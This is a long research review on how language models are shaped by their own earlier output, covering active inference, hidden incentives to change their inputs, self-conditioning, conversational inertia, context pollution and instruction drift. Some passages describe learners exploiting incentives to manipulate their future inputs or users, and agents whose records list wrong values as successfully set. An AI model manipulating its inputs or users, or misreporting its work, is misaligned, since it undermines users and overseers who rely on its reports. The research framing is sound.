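Another argument starts from *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, animals reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense by changing their predictions or by changing the world. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold puts on a coat. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes such an agent as one that assumes it reached its goals and works out which actions it most probably took. This is close to conditioning on success, and Korbak and colleagues mention active inference as related to their own view.

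In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that a language model already has most of the parts of such an agent. It has a predictive model of its input, and its output affects the world. Its output also returns as input, which they compare to a psychiatric condition in which people can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences.

In 2023, they say, models lacked a fast path from their actions back to their training. They describe how developers could close this loop by training the next model on web pages that contain the current one's output, fine-tuning new versions on users' conversations, or updating the model continuously as it works. In an example from *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier post with many of the same ideas, a model finds a good way to explain a formula, many people learn the explanation and write it down,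 and the next round of training strengthens the computation that produced it. The model's predictions have then changed the text it learns from, without any separate reward. The post adds that this doesn't require the model to want anything.

A reader of the post replied that the loop is already closed inside the context, where the model reads and writes the same text. If another program keeps inserting improbable tokens, the model's continuation will return to more probable text. The model can also write a question that leads the user to give the expected kind of answer.

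A model reads its own output as it generates, which creates a loop, but the loop alone doesn't reward the model for what its output leads to. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers, and teacher forcing never rewarded it for producing text that it could easily predict. Each token can therefore affect later ones through the context, without any training pressure to choose tokens for that effect. Fine-tuning on users' conversations can supply this pressure if the developer selects conversations that went well, because the selection conditions the training data on success.

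The theory must also explain where goals come from. In a reply to the post, janus asks why an animal is biased towards good outcomes, since a system that only reduced surprise would make the world more predictable, but not necessarily in a useful way. Defenders answer that the agent has *fixed priors*, expectations it doesn't give up, such as a normal body temperature. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) identifies this as the difference between organisms and language models. A model's predictions follow from the preceding text and the statistics of language, whereas an organism's predictions must also fit the range of sensations it has in its usual state. Instruction tuning and reward could give a model something similar, but then reward, rather than the theory, would provide much of the explanation.

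*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, tries to do without a reward function even for trained models. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to come true because the predictor holds it. "I will pick up the glass" is an action for someone whose hand moves when they think it. For a language-model agent, "next I will run the tests" would be a natural example, because a model that has written this usually goes on to run them. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. The post acknowledges that this definition can't yet handle ambitions that the agent at first thinks unlikely to succeed. Long projects often begin with such ambitions.

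Kulveit and colleagues expect tighter loops to make models more aware of themselves, much as waving a hand helps someone find themselves on a wall of security screens. janus reports that larger models often notice, while generating, that a language model is writing the text, because generated text gradually departs from human text. One commenter doubted this and asked for examples. Another reported seeing the same thing but was not allowed to share the outputs. A model that notices would still need a reason to use that knowledge.

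### Incentives to change the input

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning systems acquire an incentive to change their own inputs. A system causes *auto-induced distributional shift* when its behaviour changes the inputs it receives. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting its users better, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Such shifts can be good. A collision warning that works well leads to fewer collisions, and an agent that keeps clear notes improves its own later input.

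Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learning method responds to. An incentive to change the inputs exists if doing so would improve the score. It is *hidden* if the method would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited capacity and training.

In one small test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best predictions are zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error now and may reduce its later error by more. In a second small test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so always cooperating averages 0 per round and always defecting averages −0.5. The learner receives credit only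 for the current round, and the designers want it to defect.

Learners almost never exploited the hidden incentive in either test under ordinary gradient training, but they often did under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had improved their own future inputs scored well later, so they were copied, even though the individual updates and the measure of success were the same as in ordinary training.

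A limited time horizon didn't always hide the incentive, either. A simple method that estimates the value of each action from immediate reward alone cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when rewards were high. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

For language models, the results suggest a possible exception to the argument about teacher forcing. A developer who trains several models on human text and keeps the one that does best on long tasks is also selecting for how a model's early text affects its later text. A single choice applies much weaker selection than thousands of rounds of copying, and the learners tested had only one or two parameters to adjust. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs* considers running the prisoner's dilemma on real language models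 but concludes that the result would be hard to interpret, because the test evaluates learning methods and a finished model might cooperate by imitating people who do. Fine-tuning the model on immediate rewards within the game would be a clearer test.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets any later benefit of its actions. This restored nearly normal behaviour in both small tests, but it failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made users' interests drift further. The equivalent for language models would be for copies to exchange unfinished texts and receive credit only for their own part. That would remove the reward for manipulating later text, but also the reward for writing a useful plan.

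## Whether a model's own errors cause more errors

Models often make more mistakes late in a long task than near the start. By then the context is longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. An ordinary test can't separate the effects of these two changes, because both grow as the task goes on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated them by rewriting the model's earlier replies. This tests the central claim of the compounding view, that one error makes the next more likely.

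### The running sum

The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user sends a word from the dictionary, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the user sends "alarm", "coach" and "doubt" over three turns, and their numbers are 88, −31 and −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

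A turn counts as correct if the total changed by the right amount from the model's previous answer. If the model wrongly answers 67 at the second turn, 3 counts as correct at the third, because 67 − 64 is 3. So one error doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong, the way it did for the learner that had to alternate between two symbols.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect at the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, though a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would be enough to explain that result. The models were nearly perfect at looking up words alone and at adding two numbers alone, so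 the difficulty was in doing both while keeping track of a total.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's past replies with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A history of 99 correct replies is as long as one in which half the replies are wrong, so any difference in accuracy between the two comes from the errors. The error-free history also shows the effect of length, because errors can't explain a drop in accuracy from turn 1 when there are none in the context.

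With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, an effect called *self-conditioning*. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong replies rose, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning.

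Sinha and colleagues link this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In a conversation full of wrong sums, the examples are of an assistant that adds badly, so the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. GPT-2's repetition loops arose in the same way. If this is right, we have no particular reason to expect a larger model to avoid the problem, since it is better at picking up patterns.

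However, the researchers inserted the wrong replies in this experiment. A model's own errors may be less frequent or closer to the truth, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline in a run without inserted errors comes from self-conditioning. The researchers also read labelled failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). These are rough judgements about agents that kept repeating mistakes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do the task.

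### What reasoning and a shorter history change

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, however, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when every one was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the software may cause the effect by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model thinks about each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

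That observation suggests a third explanation specific to this task. The user's messages still contain every word, so a reasoning model can add up the whole list again and ignore its old totals. It is unclear how the scoring treated this, since correctly updating a wrong total doesn't give the true total. Models that answer directly can't recompute the list this way, because even the largest failed to add more than about six numbers in one turn. A reasoning model would also lose this option in a task where it can't redo its earlier work.

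Gemma 3 models, which lacked this kind of training, still got worse as errors accumulated, even when their history contained written-out reasoning. This version of the test is hard to make fair, because changing only the final answers makes them contradict the reasoning, while removing the reasoning leads the model to stop writing any. Telling models to recheck their totals at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

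Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns was a simpler remedy and worked better. The model kept going for longer, and the shorter the window, the better it did. This is possible because the model needs only the latest total and the new word, but few real tasks require so little context.

There is also evidence that deleting old reasoning can hurt performance. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 128-bit fingerprint. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers correctly through 196 tool calls. It got the exact fingerprint in 21 of 34 completed runs. Another 71 runs, some of them abandoned during development, never produced one. When the software removed the model's reasoning from the context at each turn, the success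 rate fell sharply. Putting the same words in the visible reply instead of the reasoning channel didn't help, and the model usually failed within the first 24 calls.

So discarding earlier reasoning at every turn doesn't generally explain why reasoning models are reliable. It may help when that reasoning contains mistakes, but hurt when the model needs the reasoning to continue its work. It is also possible that gpt-oss does badly when its context is in a format that wasn't in its training.

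### A wrong counter and an exact reminder

An error can persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger, one record per message. For each record, it had to write a line with the number of records so far, a code, the sum of two integers and a copied token, or report that the code was a duplicate. Its lines went back into its context. In 20 runs of 400 steps each, it never got the record count wrong.

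Shortly after step 100, Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's lines before the line entered the history, and changed nothing else. A correct 101, for example, became 111. When Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later, the counter was still too high by 10 in all 20 runs.

In another 20 runs with the same alteration, every later message came with a reminder of the form "last valid counter = N", where N was the true number. All 20 runs returned to the correct count, after a median of one step and at most two.

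This is a different effect from self-conditioning. After the alteration, the model started from the wrong number but added one correctly at every step, so every later turn would have been right under the running sum's scoring rule. The test shows that the model takes the count from its own last line rather than by counting the messages. That is a sensible way to do the task and arguably follows the instructions, but it leaves the model with nothing to compare the number against.

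A harder test put a block of irrelevant text before each message, which was enough to make the counter fail without any alteration.

| Text added before each message | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and exact reminder | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
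| Irrelevant block, with one reminder after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The single reminder often had less influence than the model's own history. Of the 15 runs that received it, five never returned to the true count, one did so only briefly, and four recovered but later went wrong again. Another four recovered and stayed correct to the end, and the last had too few steps left to judge. When the counter recovered, it did so in one step.

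The experimenter, who knew the true count, supplied the reminder. In real use, something outside the model would have to supply the reminder. All of these results come from one small model, compressed to 4 bits and run with reasoning switched off, on one artificial task. A reasoning model could count the messages again.

Serval also provides a little evidence that errors can increase without self-conditioning. The model got worse at spotting duplicates after step 200. To see whether earlier mistakes were responsible, Serval looked only at steps with no error of any kind before them. The error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, so the model's own mistakes can't have caused this rise. However, five errors are too few to measure the rise well, and the later duplicates were harder because the first copy was further back.

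### Copying one's own earlier replies

If in-context learning explains self-conditioning, a model should copy its own habits as well as its errors. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in agents that play games and carry out simple tasks. The paper uses the term *conversational inertia* for a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies.

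Their first evidence comes from *attention*, the operation a transformer uses to draw information from earlier positions. For each new token, the network gives every earlier position a weight, and positions with larger weights contribute more. Wan and colleagues found that for the tenth token of a reply, for instance, the model gave unusually large weights to tokens near the tenth position of earlier replies, a pattern that appears as diagonal lines in a plot of the weights. As the history grew, the share of attention on the model's own replies rose, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same.

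A maze experiment shows the effect on behaviour. The agent always started from the same square and had 60 steps to reach the goal, but the record of its previous four moves either led sensibly towards that square (left, left, up, up) or went back and forth (right, left, right, left). After the back-and-forth record, an agent that could always see its last six turns scored 3.1, while an agent whose history was cleared from time to time scored 32.8. The four recorded moves left the first agent's window after a few steps, but by then it had presumably filled the window with similar moves of its own.

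With clearing, the history grows to 12 turns, and then the software deletes everything but the latest turn. On average the agent sees about as much text as with a fixed window of six turns, but it periodically gets an almost clean start. Wan and colleagues compared clearing with other ways of handling history in eight environments: the maze, ALFWorld, WebShop, a crafting game, a frozen-lake grid, Hangman, 2048 and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. The table gives average scores out of 100.

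| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Summaries | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Same, with preference training | 59.0 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Same, with preference training | 47.9 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

Full history gave the lowest average for every model. The difference was largest in the maze, where clearing the history raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39 to 83. But GPT-4o-mini did better with full history on ALFWorld (62.0, against 54.5 with clearing) and on WebShop (45.5 against 39.8). An agent that has to remember which cupboards it has opened loses useful information when the software clears its history. In another ALFWorld task, Qwen3-8B treated the task as impossible after a surprising result and kept writing "exit" until the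 software next cleared its history.

The preference training tries to remove the habit from the model itself. At each step, Wan and colleagues had the model choose one action with its full history, $a^{\text{long}}$, and one with only its recent history, $a^{\text{short}}$. Where the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the second. With $C$ for the recent history, $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi$ for the model in training, the loss for each pair is

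$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^{\text{short}}\mid C)}{\pi_0(a^{\text{short}}\mid C)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^{\text{long}}\mid C)}{\pi_0(a^{\text{long}}\mid C)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the model makes the short-history action more probable, compared with the original model, and the long-history action less so. No one has to know which action was better. The method just assumes that the action chosen with less history is usually the less imitative one.

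With 1,000 pairs from each environment, this raised Qwen3-8B's average by 2.0 to 4.6 points, depending on how the software handled its history. Llama 3.1 8B gained at most 0.6 points, and lost 0.4 with full history. Wan and colleagues point out that Qwen3-8B had more inertia to reduce. In the crafting game, it repeated its last action 28% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama.

The attention patterns are weaker evidence than the scores. They show that the network takes in information from matching positions in its earlier replies, as a copying mechanism would need to, but a large weight doesn't mean the information changed the output. Replies in a fixed format would also produce a diagonal, because the model has to attend to the same place each time to find the format. After the preference training, the diagonal weights fell by more than 10%, a larger drop than in attention to earlier replies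 in general, and scores rose. That fits the copying explanation, but the training changed the network in other ways too. Wan and colleagues don't claim to have identified a cause. Doing so would require suppressing only the diagonal weights while the model runs and checking whether it stops repeating itself.

Deleting a turn removes both the agent's reply and the observation that followed it, so the scores also can't separate the effect of removing the agent's own text from the effect of removing observations or shortening the history. Comparing clearing with a six-turn window helps control for length, since the two leave a similar amount of history on average. A test that deleted only the agent's replies and kept the observations would be more convincing.

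### Wrong drafts and stronger models

Reasoning doesn't remove self-conditioning in every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two wrong solutions. They told the models to check each solution before writing a new one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of maths competition problems.

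| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 26.8 | 22.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 21.1 |

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B come from the family that was unaffected by wrong totals in the running sum. A model can recompute a wrong total from the user's words, but a wrong solution to a hard problem is an argument that looks reasonable, and the model may not have a better alternative. In a puzzle that involves making 24 from four given numbers, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. For most models and tasks, accuracy dropped even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.

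The strongest models lost only a few points, but this is weak evidence that the problem is fading. Cheng and colleagues chose the problems to be difficult for open models, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them. A model that finds a problem easy has little need for a draft, so harder problems would be a better test of frontier models. Six of the twelve figures for Gemini 3 Pro are also identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is odd for two different models.

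Other models had written most of the drafts, so this is mainly evidence about the effects of wrong text in general. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own attempts. Working from its own text gradually lowered its accuracy, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts raised it.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, placed wrong answers in the conversation as the assistant's earlier replies, then asked the same question again. After five wrong replies, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 36% on programming problems and 37% on spatial reasoning. In smaller models, accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of wrong replies rose from one to five.

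Most of this was repetition. On four-option science questions, Nam and colleagues picked the inserted answer at random from the three wrong options. If a model's later mistakes were unrelated to the inserted answer, about a third of them would match it. For Gemma 2 9B, 70% matched after two inserted replies and 90% after five. This is strong evidence of copying, but unlike the running sum, it doesn't show that a mistake on one question causes a mistake on a different one.

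A single wrong suggestion from the user also lowered accuracy, by 45% in programming and 39% in spatial reasoning. The wrong answer itself may therefore matter more than who wrote it.

None of these papers repeats the running-sum test with a controlled share of errors on a newer reasoning model. The 2025 Qwen3 result is still the best evidence that reasoning removes the effect in that task.

### Errors in the records of agents

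Errors come in clusters in the long records that agents produce. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, in tasks where a model must track a changing state.

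Clusters like these can arise without any error causing another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 60% of steps wrong in the hardest 5% of the work and 1.5% wrong in the rest, and that errors within each kind of work are independent. Then 41% of the steps after an error are wrong, but only 2.7% of the steps after a correct one, because an error is a sign that the agent is in a hard stretch. These rates are very close to the figures for software. Some errors in the real data surely do cause others, since an agent that edits the wrong file will often go on editing it, but we can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the clustering this explains.

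Recovery rates have the same weakness, but they show that errors aren't always permanent. For *ReflectPO* (2026), another model judged Qwen3-8B's runs on two agent benchmarks. The agent recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in about 14% of the runs that contained any. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 21% when they recovered from none.

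In the running sum, a wrong reply exists only in the text, so the experimenter can remove the error completely by correcting the history. An agent's mistake may also have changed a file or a database, and correcting the history doesn't undo that change. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents during a planning task at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there, with the wrong value still in the environment.

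When the error stayed in the history and a true note named it and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. When the history was instead rewritten to show the agent entering the correct value, the score fell from 50% to 44%. Both the note and the rewritten history put the correct value in the context. But with the rewritten history, a model has no reason to fix the entry, because the history shows that the correct value was already entered.

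The two edits also differ in that the note came from the user, while the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own. Other models had also produced the histories, so this isn't a pure test of self-written text. Still, the running sum and maze results seem to support the advice to clean up a model's context, and this result limits that advice. Such misleading records also arise without editing. Of the 1,074 original runs that the agent declared finished, 393 ended with a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully set.

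## What makes long conversations drift

In a long conversation, a poor answer may be due to the length of the context, the model's own earlier replies, or the user, who keeps adding information and setting the tone. To isolate the effect of the replies, an experiment has to vary them while keeping the user's messages the same, and preferably the length too, as the running-sum test for self-conditioning did. Experiments on real conversations rarely do this.

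### A task in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into short pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including Python programming, database queries and school maths. One problem asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one fact per message. A model that has been given the rate and the target, but not the melting, will answer three hours instead of the correct five.

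A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and decided which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces, so a model could make several attempts. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, scores were 39% lower than when the whole instruction came at once. When the pieces came together in a single message, the models scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

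A drop in average score can mean that a model solves fewer problems or that it solves them less consistently. A model that always solves the same six problems out of ten scores 60%, and so does one that solves nine of the ten, but each on only two tries out of three. Laban and Hayashi measured *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same instruction, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

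This division depends partly on the measure. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that passes six runs out of ten still has a 90th-percentile score of 100, so a fall from ten passes to six counts entirely as lost reliability. Even so, the models could usually still do the task, and a fresh attempt often succeeded. Lowering the temperature to zero helped much less in the split conversations than in single-message tests. For GPT-4o, it cut unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction came all at once, but left it at about 30 when the instruction was split.

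Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the problem to early answers. In the programming and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, since the experiment didn't control when models answered, and confusing problems may lead models to guess early. But the final programs also show traces of earlier attempts. Even the correct ones were 27% longer than correct programs written in response to a complete instruction. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, and their replies were longer, which left more room for assumptions.

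Two more versions of the test help separate the user's part in the drift from the model's. In one, the user restates all the facts in a final message. In the other, the user repeats everything so far in every message.

| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
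| One piece per message, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything in the final message recovers about half of the loss. The other half is harder to attribute to the user, because the final message contains everything the successful single message did. Only the earlier conversation differs, and it consists of true facts from the user and the model's own replies. This suggests that the replies are responsible, though this version doesn't include a test without them.

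A model's own text in the context doesn't hurt its performance on every task. When Laban and Hayashi had the two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall. The earlier translations were still in the context, but new sentences don't make them wrong the way the melting snowballs make "three hours" wrong.

Later work has found losses in newer models too. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user changes the request during the conversation, and accuracy falls by up to about 30% compared with a single message. GPT-5.1 often used up its budget of 100 tool calls on software problems of this kind. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeats the comparison between a reworded question and one given in pieces, using 750 questions that require several facts. For some systems, the rewording alone caused much of the loss,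 so the single-message control is worth running every time.

Two other studies provide less evidence about causes. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changing requirements. Between 40 and 73% of programs lost behaviour that had been correct, and later rounds seldom restored it. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used real patients' follow-up questions and found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. But the second question may be harder than the first, and in both studies the model's replies accumulated along with the rest of the conversation, which makes their effect hard to separate.

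### Taking the replies away

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its later answers by removing those replies from the history. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from two public collections and had four models answer each message from the second round on. The models were Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model answered once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reduced-history answer was better than the full-history one, and which of the two stayed closer to the topic.

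| What remains of the earlier conversation | Models that held up on quality | Models that held up on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

A model "held up" if its answers were statistically no worse than with the full history, or if the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most ten percentage points, a generous margin. Summaries and the last exchange each used roughly an eighth of the context.

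So little history is enough partly because people often change the subject. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% asked for a specific change, such as Python instead of Java, which a model can often make by starting again from the user's earlier messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back to something without saying what to change.

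Removing the earlier replies hurt most on follow-up messages. In one conversation, the user asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. Without its earlier reply, a model cannot identify the second reference. On follow-ups, GPT-5.2 won only about 30% of comparisons when given the user's messages without the earlier replies, and Qwen3-4B won about 40%.

Only two of the four reduced versions, the summaries and the user's messages alone, change the replies without altering the user's side. Even these don't fully test the effect of self-written text, because the replies in the main experiment came from logs and were written by GPT-4 or another model. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history. GPT-OSS-20B and the small DeepSeek model did at least as well without their replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave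 better answers with them. GPT-5.2 was the strongest model in the study, and its earlier replies helped it overall, although they did harm in particular places.

The cleanest result comes from 103 of Laban and Hayashi's split maths problems. Here the models' own replies accumulated, the user's messages were the same in both conditions, and every problem had a known answer, so the score didn't depend on a judge's opinion. Removing the replies restored part of the lost accuracy. These problems are only a few sentences long, so the length of the context is an unlikely explanation. In some cases, a model had invented a detail early on and built on it for several turns, or had decided too soon that the problem was impossible. (A system message also told the models to concentrate on the latest message when their replies were missing, and that instruction may have helped.)

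### Errors that carry over

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors and habits that pass from one reply to the next. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model could see its earlier code and kept a distance measure that suited UMAP but caused a bug with t-SNE. It wrote a correct program when the earlier code was not in its context.

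Factual errors carry over as well. Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, and in the next turn copied both into the methods section of an abstract. A pattern of reasoning can also persist. When a user asked what a program for storing recipes should contain, a model's reasoning turned into a list of about 30 items that began with "Also". Two turns later, its reasoning contained more than 50 such items.

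One example is a real conversation with GPT-4 about a program that should have kept a population of ten candidate solutions. The model made a change that cut the population to two. Its next repair gave eight, and the one after that gave two again. The user finally asked for a summary to paste into a new chat. In each repair, the model adjusted the same few lines and never looked at the function that caused the bug. We can't determine from one conversation whether it repeated this approach because of its earlier attempts or because it never understood the bug.

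To estimate how common this is, Huang and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label 729 replies from GPT-5.2. It found pollution in about 14% of replies and 39% of conversations. The largest category, with 39 cases, was replies that followed an earlier answer instead of the user's new request. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again, all 96 cases in the three main categories disappeared.

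This shows that length alone isn't enough to cause those errors, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. A false claim about *The Bell Jar* can't carry over from a history that never mentions the book, so some of these categories were bound to end up with no cases. Some cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with its original history, because replies vary between runs and the labels are uncertain. A better comparison would correct the error in the earlier reply and change nothing else.

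Using a model as judge also limits the rest of the study. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic. That agreement is good, but it comes from one reader and 20 cases per model. GPT-5 also read the whole conversation before judging, so the old replies could have distracted it in the same way as the models under test. When it saw only the user's messages in a second version, answers written without the earlier replies often did about as well as those written with them. The main result for that condition therefore depends somewhat on what the judge reads.

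Length limits may also have affected the verdicts. Qwen3-4B could produce at most 1,024 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, and GPT-5 flagged several of Qwen3-4B's answers as cut off. Summaries made the four models' answers about a quarter shorter, so Qwen3-4B's shorter answers may have won just because they were complete.

### Fading instructions

A conversation can also drift in character while the answers remain correct. The earliest careful measurements tested whether a model keeps following its *system prompt*, the developer's instructions at the start of the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds with different system prompts, such as one requiring every reply to be in French and another requiring constant joy. At each round,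 the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the reply still followed the instruction.

Over 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. The drift also appeared when the partner had no instruction.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in attention. In a smaller Llama model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's message had come in. If attention spread evenly over the growing context, that share would fall steadily with every new token. So the model's own tokens seem to take less attention away from the instructions than the partner's do. The evidence is thin, because the published curves show a single attention head in 12 conversations, and Li and colleagues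 treat the link between attention and drift as a hypothesis. Both models are also old.

### The Assistant Axis

A later paper, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), measures drift inside the network. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 240 questions as 275 characters, from consultants and editors to ghosts and prophets. They recorded each model's average internal activity when it played each character and when it answered in its ordinary manner. Subtracting the average across characters from the ordinary activity gives a direction they call the *Assistant Axis*. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its trained role as a helpful assistant.

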